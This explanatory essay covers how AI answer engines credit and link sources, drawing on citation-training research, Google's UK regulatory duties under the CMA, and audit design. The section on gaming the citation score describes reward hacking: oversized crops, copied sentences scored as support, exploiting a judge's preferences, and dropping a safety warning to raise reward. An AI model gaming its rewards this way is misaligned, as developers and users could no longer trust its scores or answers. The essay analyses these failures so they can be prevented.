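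The engine should also encourage the user to check its answer, though a pharmacist who knows the user's other medicines may be more useful than a web page. It is risky to expect users to seek this advice unprompted, because a reassuring answer gives them no reason to. Engines don't reliably add a warning either. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues of searches about baby care and pregnancy, which found that AI Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical safeguards.

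Suppose a user asks what a local newspaper's long investigative report found about pollution from a landfill. The engine should name the newspaper in the text of the answer, because the findings are the newspaper's own and the landfill's owner may dispute them. It should also link to the original report, even if a larger outlet's rewrite ranks higher in search, and tell the user if the original is behind a paywall.

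The engine has a strong reason to encourage a visit here, because a few sentences can't reproduce the documents, the interviews and the owner's reply. In Venkit and colleagues' study, 19 of the 21 participants raised concerns about engines picking out only part of what a source said. The engine should still state the main finding, then tell the user what else the report contains, such as the water tests for each street. That gives a user who lives nearby a reason to open the report, while one who wanted only the main finding can stop there.

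## Training a model to credit and link

Developers can train a model to do part of what those four answers require, such as linking to the right passage of a drug label. Published training methods mostly teach a model to support its statements, but users don't always have a reason to open a link that supports a statement.

### From human raters to automatic scores

OpenAI built an early answer engine for *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser so it could search, follow links and quote extracts. It then used the extracts to write an answer. The model learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations. People also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the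 reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The researchers wanted references mainly so that raters could judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation was enough to show that it was true. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. Those figures rose to 90% and 80% when it declined to answer the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest. But the model wrote each answer before its quotation, and its training did nothing to ensure that the quotation reflected the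 reason for the answer. Menick and colleagues also warn that a supported claim can be false, because the model sometimes picked misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) compared training a model with one overall score for each answer to training it with separate scores for different qualities. The separate scores worked better on almost every measure. They raised citation recall and precision, and correctness generally held steady or improved. After this training, LLaMA-2, a much smaller model first trained on ChatGPT's answers, matched or beat ChatGPT.

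SelfCite (Chuang et al., 2025) introduced a test of what the model had relied on. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) group it with methods that remove parts of the text a model has read and run the model again. A developer can run this test as often as the computing budget allows and train on the results.

### Learning from example answers

Developers now usually begin by fine-tuning a model on example answers that contain good citations. A stronger model often writes these examples. The model being trained learns to imitate them word by word, including where the citation markers go.

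*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that models tend to treat a citation number as a generic placeholder, and so attach the wrong number or one that doesn't exist. The method replaces the model's internal representation of each number with the average of its representations of the words in the matching document. When the model is about to cite, it compares its current state with these averages and picks the closest document. On the three question sets in ALCE, this improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% over Front, an earlier method that trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

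Imitation training shows the model good answers but gives it no feedback on its own mistakes. Many developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program or judge model scores them, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail. DR Tulu is an open model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. Each time it practiced a question, it wrote eight answers, and training favored those that scored above their average. The score combined a grade for content with rewards for searching, correct formatting and good citations.

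In its answers, DR Tulu marks each cited claim with the ID of a snippet that its searches returned. To calculate the citation reward, the training software first checks whether those IDs are real:

R = distinct cited IDs that match a retrieved snippet ÷ distinct cited IDs

If the answer has no citations, R is 0. The software then splits the answer into claims, and a judge model gives each one two grades:

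- **Support (r)** is 1 if the cited snippets, taken together, fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim with no citation gets 0 if the judge decides that it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.
- **Relevance (p)** is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.

The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, or 0 if both are 0:

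f = 2 × r × p ÷ (r + p)

The final reward combines the average claim score with the share of real IDs:

citation reward = 0.6 × average f + 0.4 × R

Suppose the model makes three claims about the weedy lawn:

| Claim | Cited snippet | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taller grass shades out weeds | States exactly this | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mowing at 8 cm halved the weeds in a trial | Reports the halving but not the height | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
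| The herbicide is poisonous to dogs | None, though the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average claim score is 0.56. Both cited IDs are real, so R is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.73.

If the model invented an ID for the warning about dogs, R would fall to two-thirds and the reward to 0.60. If it found a snippet that fully supported the warning, the reward would rise to 0.93, but if it deleted the warning, the reward would still rise to 0.90. This formula rewards leaving out a useful warning almost as much as finding a source for it, so the grade for content has to favor answers that keep the warning.

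The relevance grade rarely changes the score. A snippet that supports a claim is nearly always relevant to it, and a claim whose snippets don't support it already scores 0. The judge also grades all the snippets for a claim together, so a model can probably add four unsupportive snippets to a supportive one without lowering its score. ALCE's precision score would count those four as failures. The formula also doesn't distinguish the university's announcement of the lawn trial from a gardening site's rewrite, as long as both snippets support the claim.

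### How much the citation reward contributed

Shao and colleagues measured citations on 100 questions about scientific literature:

| Stage of training | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After example answers | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |

A Google model graded this test, whereas an OpenAI model graded answers during training. This makes it less likely that DR Tulu had merely learned to write answers that one particular model scores highly.

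The gains of 25 and 20 points in the last stage come from reinforcement learning as a whole. To isolate the effect of the citation reward, the researchers continued training the model from step 650 both with and without it. At step 1,300, the average score across four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The researchers conclude that the content grade drove the improvement in DR Tulu's reports.

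That conclusion concerns overall quality, and they don't give separate citation scores for the two versions. But the overall score on the scientific questions averages four measures, including citation precision and citation recall. It was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without, so dropping the reward can't have made citations much worse unless the other two measures improved enough to compensate. Both versions had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the comparison tests whether keeping it for another 650 helped, not whether the model needed it to learn to cite.

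The main training run suggests that the model did need the citation reward again later. The researchers switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge slowed training. The model's citations then got worse, so they switched it back on from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000. This wasn't a controlled test, but other developers may see the same decline if they train a model to cite and then go on training it for something else.

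*MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although for an unusual kind of citation. The model answers questions about images of document pages and cites its evidence by drawing a box around part of the page. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without citation rewards, then measured how much each version's boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

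| Rewards used | Correct answers | Citation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 36.1% |
| No citation rewards | 54.2% | 20.6% |
| No answer reward | 53.2% | 41.7% |

Citation rewards improved the answers as well as the citations, perhaps because a model that has to locate its evidence is less likely to answer from the wrong part of the page. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters also cited better after this training, but its answers didn't always improve. The two goals seem to compete to some extent, since the model drew its best boxes when it got no reward for a correct answer (last row).

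### Gaming the citation score

MCite-RL also provides an example of reward hacking, which means raising a training score in a way that defeats its purpose. One of its two citation rewards was for coverage, the share of the correct region inside the model's crop of the page, and the other was for overlap. When Zhao and colleagues removed only the overlap reward, the model made its crops too large, and citation overlap fell to 13.2%, lower than with no citation rewards.

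If the correct region takes up a tenth of the page, a box around the whole page has perfect coverage but an overlap of only 0.1. An answer engine could similarly cite a 300-page report for every claim, or attach every page it had read. That would make the citations more likely to include the supporting passage, but it wouldn't help a reader find it.

Copying is harder to prevent. If the model copies a sentence from a page and cites the page, the citation gets full marks for support, as Bing Chat's close paraphrases did in the 2023 audit. A model rewarded for support may learn to string copied sentences together instead of answering the question. The publisher then has its text copied, and readers have less reason to open its page.

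Shao and colleagues say copying is one habit their "evolving rubrics" can suppress. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one question. Before training, a model searches the web on the question and writes the first criteria from what it finds. During training, a model reads the eight answers and the searches behind them, then writes new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse. Some of these subtract points. For example, if three of the eight lawn answers consisted of copied sentences, the model could add a penalty for copying. The software drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps at most five per question, choosing those on which scores differ most.

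The researchers did not measure whether this reduces copying. They tested negative criteria on a single request, for a survey of research on retrieval, which the model sometimes answered with Python code. Such answers became less common with evolving rubrics. The method probably works best on a new habit. If all eight answers consisted of copied sentences, a penalty for copying would lower every score equally, and there would be no better answer for training to reinforce.

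A high training score is weak evidence of success. When the researchers skipped the example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model earned a higher training reward than the standard version but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest it may have learned to exploit the judge's preferences. Gao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in 2023, when nearly half of an automatically measured improvement in recall didn't show up in human grades. A developer should therefore test the finished model with a different judge and with people, and should also check qualities that a citation score doesn't measure, such as whether the answer still includes the warning about dogs.

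### Rewarding the right source

None of these rewards would teach a model to prefer the university's announcement to a rewrite of it. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find one particular source. They took passages from computer science papers, removed the citation from each, and had the model search a large index of papers for the missing source. The model could take five kinds of action, such as searching the index or inspecting a paper. It earned a reward of 1 for choosing the paper the original author had cited and 0 for choosing any other. It could choose only papers its searches had returned, so it couldn't invent one.

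After training on 350 passages, a 4-billion-parameter model found the author's source for 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%. On biomedical papers, which it had not trained on, its accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. A baseline that searched for the first eight significant words of the passage and took the top result found the source 35.5% of the time.

Accuracy in this test is the product of two rates:

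accuracy = share of searches that return the source × share of returned sources that the model chooses

Training raised the rate at which the model's searches found the right paper from 58.6% to 68.1%. The rate at which the model recognized that paper once it appeared was already fairly high, and rose from 84.2% to 87.7%. If only the search rate had improved, accuracy would have reached 57.4%, so better searching accounts for about 8 of the 10.4 points gained. Choi and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning on successful searches, so simple imitation might have worked as well.

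The author's citation also doesn't always identify who deserves credit. Kochetkov, for instance, cited Creative Commons for a figure that the AI Disclosures Project had measured. If his sentence were a training example, the model would score 1 for choosing the Creative Commons page and 0 for choosing the original study. Authors often cite a convenient review or a well-known paper, and a model trained on their choices would learn to do the same.

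To train a model to link to original sources on the web, a developer would need passages whose origin is known. Licensed copies of news articles often carry a credit line identifying the source, and researchers could match press releases to the articles that rewrite them. The model would receive a reward of 1 only for linking to the original. It could still take shortcuts, such as always choosing the page with the earliest date or the most official address, so the training set should include cases where those rules give the wrong answer.

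### Right answers with missing citations

A model can also give the right answer but cite only part of the evidence for it, which Buchmann and Gurevych call citation failure. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004. If the model answers correctly but cites only the second document, the reader can't use the citation to check that Kinshasa is the capital.

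Researchers tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known supporting documents, and scored citations only where the answer was correct. When one document was enough, nearly every model with more than 3 billion parameters cited it over 95% of the time. When the answer required a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary ones and the smaller Qwen3-8B cited 68.0%. Most models cited too few documents. They were most likely to cite the document containing the words of the answer, and more likely to omit those needed for earlier steps.

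A producer's page can therefore be essential to an answer and get no credit because it supplied an intermediate fact. DR Tulu's reward only mildly discourages this omission. The claim would still score 0.67 if the judge decided that the coup report alone partly supported it.

Adding citations afterwards can fill some of these gaps. Buchmann and Gurevych combined a model's own citations with measures of the model's attention to each document and of how well each document matched the answer in a separate search. This improved citation scores by an average of at least 5% in relative terms, without retraining the model itself.

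The advantage of adding citations after writing an answer depends on the task. Saxena and colleagues' results favored it on ALCE but showed little difference on scientific papers, where the combined score for precision and recall was 26% for citing afterwards and 27% for citing while writing. On long documents, citing afterwards recovered more of the reference citations (78% against 65%), but the combined score was 12% for both. Two librarians checked samples from all the methods and found that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of the others.

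Retrieval helped a lot whichever way the model cited. On the fact-checking set, a model that cited while writing scored 27% without retrieved pages and 77% with them. Saxena and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can add to good retrieval but can't replace it. This fits ATTRICITE's results, where most of the gain came from better searches. A developer whose engine often cites the wrong page should check whether the right one was among the search results before paying to train the model.

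### What a link-sending reward could measure

A citation reward makes a link more likely to support the text. To train a model to send users to sources when users need them, a developer would need a different reward, which could be based on how many links the model offers, a judgment of whether those links would help, or how many clicks they get.

Developers already give models basic rewards for including links. DR Tulu's formatting reward gives 0.3 points out of 1 for including at least one citation. Its answers soon earned full marks for format, after which this reward had little further effect on training. A reward for each additional link would continue to have an effect, but the model could earn it by adding unnecessary links. Training on people's preferences could also encourage unnecessary links, since *Search Arena* found that irrelevant citations made answers more popular.

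It would be better to reward links that would help the user, although this is harder to score. Suppose a judge model writes five follow-up questions about the newspaper's landfill investigation before it sees any answers. They might include the results for each street and the owner's reply. A second judge then checks how many of the five a user could resolve from the answer and the linked pages together. One possible reward is:

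link reward = C × follow-ups resolved ÷ follow-ups asked − 0.05 × number of links

Here C is 1 if the answer fully covers what the user asked and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an answer gives the main finding and links to the original report, and together these resolve four of the five follow-ups. It scores 0.8 − 0.05, or 0.75. If it links to the newspaper's home page instead and resolves only one, it scores 0.15. An answer that uses eight links to resolve the same four follow-ups scores 0.40. An answer that withholds the main finding to make people click scores below zero.

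A follow-up question counts whether the answer or the linked page resolves it, so the model gains nothing by leaving information out of the answer and relying on the page to supply it. The model could still exploit the reward by linking to a long encyclopedia article or a rewrite that covers more of the follow-ups than the original does. Website owners could also fill their pages with likely follow-up questions. Taking the questions from records of real conversations would make the reward harder to exploit, and a separate reward for linking to original sources would protect the newspaper.

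Clicks come from real users, but a model can get more of them by giving worse answers, as the mower example showed. They are also too rare to train on efficiently. At a click rate of 1%, about what the Pew study found for sources in AI Overviews, only 8% of groups of eight answers would contain a click. In the other 92%, every answer would score zero, so the group would provide no training signal. A company could instead train a reward model on its logs to predict clicks, but the answer engine might then learn to write teasers that the reward model overrates.

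DR Tulu, ATTRICITE and MCite-RL don't reward clicks or score what a page would add to the answer. Companies that run answer engines have the data to try both and may have done so without publishing the results. Of the three options, I would start by rewarding links to pages that would add to the answer, and use clicks only to check whether people open the links that the judge rates highly.

### What prompts and page design can do without training

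Prompting is the easiest method to try. The model behind DR Tulu reached 53.7% precision with instructions and search tools but no training in citation. Bridgman and Owen got models to name news outlets far more often by asking for citations and naming the outlet in the question. Prompts work less well when the form of citation is unfamiliar. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model in MCite-RL had an average citation overlap of 0.04%, and GPT-4o's was only 3.4%.

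Software can guarantee some things that training only makes more likely. GopherCite produced exact quotations about 75% of the time after its first round of training. The researchers then restricted the words it could choose while quoting, so that every quotation had to match the source. An answer engine's software can likewise reject an ID that matches no retrieved page, test each link before displaying it, and remove a citation when a judge model finds that the source doesn't support the claim. But if the software leaves the claim in place, the user may be unable to tell that it failed the check.

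A designer can name the publisher beside each claim and show the supporting passage when the user taps the link, but neither feature corrects a bad choice of source. If the engine cites a rewrite of the landfill investigation, a prominent link will send people to the rewrite rather than the original.

A developer could first try using a prompt to get the model to write the sentence that tells users what else the newspaper's report contains. The prompt might instruct the model to answer the question fully, then name one thing on the linked page that the answer leaves out. A judge could check whether the page contains that thing, and the company could show the sentence to a random half of users to see whether more of them opened the report than in the other half. If the prompt worked, the company would not need to train the model to write the sentence.

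## Writing attribution into rules and release standards

A company may know how to make its answer engine credit sources well and still decide that the work isn't worth doing. In the UK, Google is no longer entirely free to make that choice. On June 3, 2026, the competition authority, the CMA, imposed a conduct requirement on Google. Conduct requirements are binding rules for firms that the CMA has designated as having strategic market status. Most of this one took effect on December 3.

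### What the UK rule requires

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the binding requirements. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI, and it must explain how it uses the rest. It must also give publishers data on how users engage with their content, and attribute that content properly. It may not penalize publishers who opt out, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary search. "Publisher" means anyone who puts content on the web, so the university, the gardening site and the herbicide maker all qualify.

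Paragraph 8 requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that publishers' content in its AI search features is attributed "clearly, accurately" and that users have "a clear means to access" it. These steps must take account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". Google must also publish an explanation of the steps and of how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI answers.

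The duty is to take "reasonable steps", so Google hasn't necessarily broken the rule if an AI Overview credits the wrong newspaper for the landfill investigation. Its position would be weaker if such errors were common and it had no system for finding them. The reference to design and variety also gives Google a reason to leave some sources out. Google described much the same balance when it explained how it displays links.

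The duty in paragraph 8 applies only to features inside Google Search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. It does not cover answers in the Gemini app, although the opt-out extends to the Gemini assistant and to the models that Google sells to developers. Publishers anywhere in the world benefit from the duty, but only when Google shows the answer to someone in the UK, so an auditor testing compliance has to run the searches from there.

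The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* set out what the authority expects, though Google may comply in another way if it can show that its approach meets the rule. Under the notes, Google should explain how it decides which content to attribute, how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions, and what publishers can do to identify mistakes. Google may leave out commercial information if disclosing it would significantly harm its business, but it has to tell the CMA what it left out and why. It can't withhold information just because it might persuade publishers to opt out.

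### The data publishers receive

Under the notes, Google should give each publisher its impressions, clicks and click-through rate in AI features, separately from ordinary search. Publishers should also have a way to identify visits from AI features, so they can use their own analytics to see whether these visitors stay, subscribe or buy. The CMA preferred this to a quality score calculated by Google, partly because publishers would trust their own figures more.

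Publishers had asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that separate figures would be less reliable because people move between the two in a single search, and the CMA did not require them. Combined figures are harder to interpret. Suppose a site gets 10,000 impressions in AI Overviews with a click-through rate of 1%, and 10,000 in AI Mode with a rate of 0.2%. Its combined rate is 0.6%. If the next month it gets 5,000 impressions in AI Overviews and 15,000 in AI Mode, the combined rate falls to 0.4%, although the rate in each feature is unchanged. The publisher might wrongly blame its headlines for the drop.

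*Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reports that on November 2, Google had nothing to announce about adding more data to its AI reports. Google announced the click data two days before the rule took effect, in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026).

*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google also began showing site owners broad groups of the searches in which their sites appeared. Google withheld individual queries, saying that many are unique and could reveal who typed them. Publishers had asked the CMA for information about queries but hadn't secured it, so Google went further here than the CMA's notes.

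The click counts may not show how often people click citations. An AI Overview can contain a box of Top Stories headlines as well as citations, and Wilson-Beales points out that Google doesn't explain in its help pages whether the report counts clicks on those headlines. If it does, a publisher could see a high click-through rate even if hardly anyone clicks its citations. At launch, other software also couldn't collect the figures from Search Console, so publishers had to export them by hand.

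None of this data measures the visits that an AI answer prevented. Some publishers asked for metrics that would let them compare traffic with and without AI features, but the CMA did not change the data it expected. It wanted to help publishers decide whether to opt out, and a count of the clicks they could lose by opting out is useful for that, even though it is a poor measure of the harm already done.

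### How the wording changed

The CMA published its draft on January 28, 2026, and changed it after hearing from Google, publishers and others. The revision made the attribution duty more specific in some ways but removed several things an auditor could have measured.

| Draft or proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "Sufficient" attribution | Reasonable steps toward clear, accurate attribution and a clear means of access |
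| Attribution of content that made a "significant contribution" | Phrase removed |
| Metrics on factuality | An explanation of how Google ensures and measures factuality |
| A complaints process for bad attribution | An explanation of how publishers can flag it |
| An initial independent baseline report | Google's own plan and regular reports |

Many respondents had found "sufficient" too weak and wanted the rule to demand "prominent" attribution or set a minimum standard. The CMA agreed that the word was ambiguous and replaced it with "clearly" and "accurately", along with the duty to provide access. But it declined to prescribe a design, because people can reasonably disagree about the best one and a fixed design could make search worse or slow down new ideas. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* describes the result as requiring a link that is easy to spot.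 That reading is generous, because a link inside a menu of sources can be a clear means of access for someone who opens the menu and still be easy to miss.

The CMA dropped "significant contribution" because it was vague and because it is technically hard to identify which sources contributed significantly to an answer. The research on influence supports this reasoning. However, the final text doesn't replace the phrase. It requires Google to attribute publishers' content "in" its AI features, but does not specify whether a page that shaped two sentences without being quoted counts as being in the answer.

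Google objected to publishing factuality metrics because they would reveal sensitive information to competitors and help people game its systems. The CMA accepted that AI answers can't always be accurate. It reasoned that publishing figures for Google alone would put Google at a disadvantage, because nobody could compare them with other companies' figures. It had also seen no evidence that Google was less factual than similar services.

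These are reasonable objections to publishing a figure for one company, but they don't rule out giving it to the CMA privately. Google already has to send the CMA a confidential compliance report. A confidential error rate would have shown the CMA whether answers were getting better or worse without revealing anything to competitors or the public. The lack of evidence is also a weak reason not to measure, since measuring would provide that evidence.

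Publishers also wanted a process for asking Google to correct misattributed content. The CMA thought this would be too onerous, because Google might have to act on complaints from a sizable fraction of the several billion websites it indexes. The CMA also noted that Google already collects feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that a publisher who remains concerned can withdraw the affected content.

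Withdrawal is a poor remedy for misattribution. If an overview credits a rewrite of the local newspaper's landfill investigation, the newspaper can withdraw its own report, but the rewrite stays, and the newspaper is then even less likely to get the credit. Google argued that page-level opt-outs wouldn't fix systemic attribution problems, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Until page-level controls become compulsory on March 3, 2027, the rule doesn't guarantee that a newspaper can withdraw a single article without withdrawing everything in the same directory.

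The thumbs-down button doesn't fill the gap either. Users will rarely know when an answer credits the wrong newspaper, and the CMA acknowledges that publishers can't see what Google does with the feedback. In its August explainer, the CMA tells publishers to expect information on how to flag inaccurate or missing attribution, but this doesn't give them a right to a reply. A narrower process, limited to cases where the publisher supplies a screenshot and proof that it published first, would have addressed much of the CMA's concern about volume.

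### What Google has to report

Google must appoint a "nominated officer" to monitor its compliance and sign its reports. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* gives this schedule:

| Period covered | Report due |
|---|---|
| June 3 to December 3, 2026 | January 3, 2027 |
| December 4, 2026 to June 3, 2027 | July 3, 2027 |
| June 4, 2027 to June 3, 2028, then yearly | July 3, 2028, then yearly |

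The first report covers only one day on which the rule was in force. It can describe Google's preparations, but the first evidence of how the rule works in practice isn't due until July 2027. After that, a yearly report may have to cover several versions of the product. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again* that Google changed how it displays links in May 2026 and again in October. Schwartz felt that Google's efforts to encourage clicks kept failing.

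Google has to report figures on the opt-out controls, such as how many publishers use each one. It also has to describe how it checks that the controls work, and the notice suggests adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. For attribution, the notice calls for a detailed description of Google's approach, any changes to it, and copies of its published explanations. It doesn't call for the share of citations that support the text or the share of links that work.

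The CMA could still ask for those figures. Google's overall assessment must include relevant supporting data and enable the CMA to verify whether Google has complied. Google must also disclose whether it carried out any audits, with their methods and results. The CMA should therefore see the results of any internal citation tests, but the rule gives Google little reason to start testing if it doesn't already, because audits aren't required.

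Several publishers and trade bodies wanted an independent audit at the outset. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate, and proposed to rely on its internal processes. The CMA decided that Google's implementation plan and regular reports made an initial independent report unnecessary. If the CMA has concerns later, it can commission one from an outside expert, known as a skilled person.

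That saves money if Google complies, but nobody can measure the baseline later. Answers change from week to week, so without a saved sample from before December 3, an expert appointed in 2028 would struggle to tell whether the rule had improved them. Independent research, such as Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches, is only a partial substitute.

The CMA says it may judge the attribution duty by how often AI features provide links and how many they provide, or by evidence of users' trust. Either would be misleading as the main measure. Google could increase the number of links by adding irrelevant ones, and people's trust rose even when Li and Aral showed them invalid links. Grading a random sample of answers for whether the cited pages support them would provide much better evidence.

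The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement. But to prove a breach of paragraph 8, it would have to show that Google's steps were unreasonable, and it has not set a maximum acceptable error rate.

### How Google and publishers have responded

IBA Global Insight's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Google has said it supports the CMA's goals of fairness and publisher choice, and that it began testing a new opt-out control in June. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google planned to offer the control globally, and the global rollout began in August. A rule for one country can therefore change a product everywhere, at least where running two versions would be inconvenient.

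Google also published new documents on how its AI search picks pages. *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026) covered them on December 5. Paragraph 8 requires the kind of explanation these documents give, but explaining the process doesn't establish how often it goes wrong.

*Feedback on Publisher Conduct Requirements on Google's general search services* (2026), an anonymous response to the consultation, argued that the draft addressed neither the risks the CMA had identified nor other, greater ones. Others worried that publishers would be afraid to use the opt-out because AI Overviews had become so prominent. By contrast, a Press Gazette headline said it would be a "travesty" if publishers didn't use it.

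Some publishers may already have given up the choice to opt out of AI indexing. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that new deals with Google prevent it. The CMA's notes allow Google to negotiate such agreements about a publisher's use of the controls. A publisher that signs one gets something in return, but it can no longer respond to bad attribution by withdrawing its pages.

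The ban on retaliation is also limited, because it protects a publisher's place only in search outside the AI features. Wilson-Beales notes reports, which Google hasn't confirmed, that a site that opts out could lose its place in the Top Stories box inside an AI Overview. Since that box is part of an AI feature, Google could argue that opting out includes being removed from it.

### Which properties an outsider can test

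The rule touches on most of the eight properties that "crediting sources" can mean, but it states only some of them in a way that an outsider can check.

| Property | Relevant wording | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | "Clear means to access" | Share of links that open the right page |
| The page supports the statement | "Accurately" | Share of citations that support the text |
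| Every statement that needs support has it | None | Can be measured, but the rule doesn't demand it |
| The original gets the credit | "Accurately", on a broad reading | Cases where the original is known |
| The pages the engine used get credit | Content "in" AI features is attributed | Little without Google's logs |
| The citation reflects what the model relied on | Google explains how it chooses what to attribute | Almost nothing |
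| The link is visible | "Clearly" | Where the link appears, on each device |
| Users follow the link | Publishers receive click data | Each publisher's own clicks |

The second row depends on what "accurately" means. The CMA says it wants attribution to let users test whether an answer is true, and a page that doesn't support the answer doesn't help them do that. Under the notes, attribution should also be "meaningful" and help people decide what to trust. An auditor who grades whether the cited page supports the claim is therefore testing something the rule was meant to secure. Google could still argue that an attribution is accurate if it names the page correctly, whether or not the page supports the claim, and a court might accept that narrower reading.

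The original source has a weaker claim to credit, because a rewritten press release is also a publisher's content, and citing it may accurately show where Google found the fact. The CMA could settle this by adding a sentence to its notes, which it can update while the rule is in force. For example, it could say that it expects Google to take reasonable steps to credit the original source when a retrieved page names it.

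### Other countries

In most other places, the disputes are about payment and permission, and attribution is a side issue. The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of online content for AI. It is asking whether publishers could keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing their place in search, and whether Google paid them appropriately. The CMA says it will take account of developments there. A finding against Google might get publishers an opt-out or a fee, but it wouldn't necessarily make citations more accurate.

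Two other parts of EU law come closer. The rules that now cover ChatGPT provide for independent audits and researchers' access to data, which the UK rule doesn't require. And the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories, including Google, to accept and act on substantiated copyright complaints. Those complaints concern copying rather than credit, but they show that a very large company can run a complaints process when it can dismiss cases that lack evidence.

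Brazil's competition authority opened a case in 2019 about Google's use of news content in search, years before AI Overviews existed. A bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 would require AI developers to disclose the protected works they used and pay for them. That disclosure would cover the model as a whole, so a reader couldn't use it to find the source of a particular answer.

In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had attributed made-up stories to it. In the United States, The New York Times made a similar allegation against OpenAI and Microsoft as part of a claim that false attribution damages its trademark. In both cases, the alleged harm is to the name of the publisher that gets the credit. That argument doesn't help a publisher that gets no credit, such as a local newspaper whose investigation reaches readers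 under someone else's name.

American courts have also asked for proof of harm. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies in the government's search monopoly case against Google and refused to order an opt-out for publishers, for lack of evidence that they had been harmed. Agarwal and Sen didn't run their experiment until four months later. A court considering the question now would have much better evidence of lost visits, but still little evidence that publishers had produced less as a result, and none that better citations would bring the visits back.

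The CMA could act on less evidence than an American court, because a court has to connect a remedy to the illegal conduct it has found. The CMA has to decide that a requirement is proportionate and likely to benefit consumers, and it did so while admitting that the benefits were hard to state precisely. This lets a regulator act before the damage is done, but the regulator then needs to measure whether its rule works, and measurement is the weakest part of the UK scheme.

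### What AI companies promise and measure

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to respect creators and their intellectual property rights. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic likewise asks the model to care about creators' rights while recognizing that brief quotation and analysis can be legitimate. A model could follow this guidance by declining to reproduce a whole article, but the guidance doesn't specify whether the model should name the newspaper, link to the original or tell the user what else the article contains.

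A more useful instruction would be specific enough to grade. For example, it could require the model to cite the earliest source it has retrieved, put the citation next to the claim, and leave a claim uncited if no retrieved page supports it. Testers could write test cases for each requirement and report how often the model complied.

Companies also publish system cards, which report test results for a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported how often the model made factual claims that a grading model with web access found to be wrong. But a model can be right and still cite badly, so a card that reported only factual errors would miss unsupported citations like those Onweller and colleagues found in the later GPT-5.4.

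A system card can cover only how the model itself handles attribution. A developer can give the model a fixed set of pages, ask it questions and report citation recall and precision, along with how often it credits the original when the set also contains a copy. Anyone could then compare two models on the same pages. A finished answer engine would still need its own test, because the model's results wouldn't predict how the product performs once its search system chooses different pages and its designer decides which links to show.

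### An illustrative release test

Suppose a regulator wanted to test every large answer engine before a major release. An auditor uses the product's own website or app to ask 400 everyday questions and 200 about health, law and money, where a mistake could hurt someone. The auditor also asks another 200 questions about findings whose original source is known, such as the university's lawn trial or the newspaper's landfill investigation.

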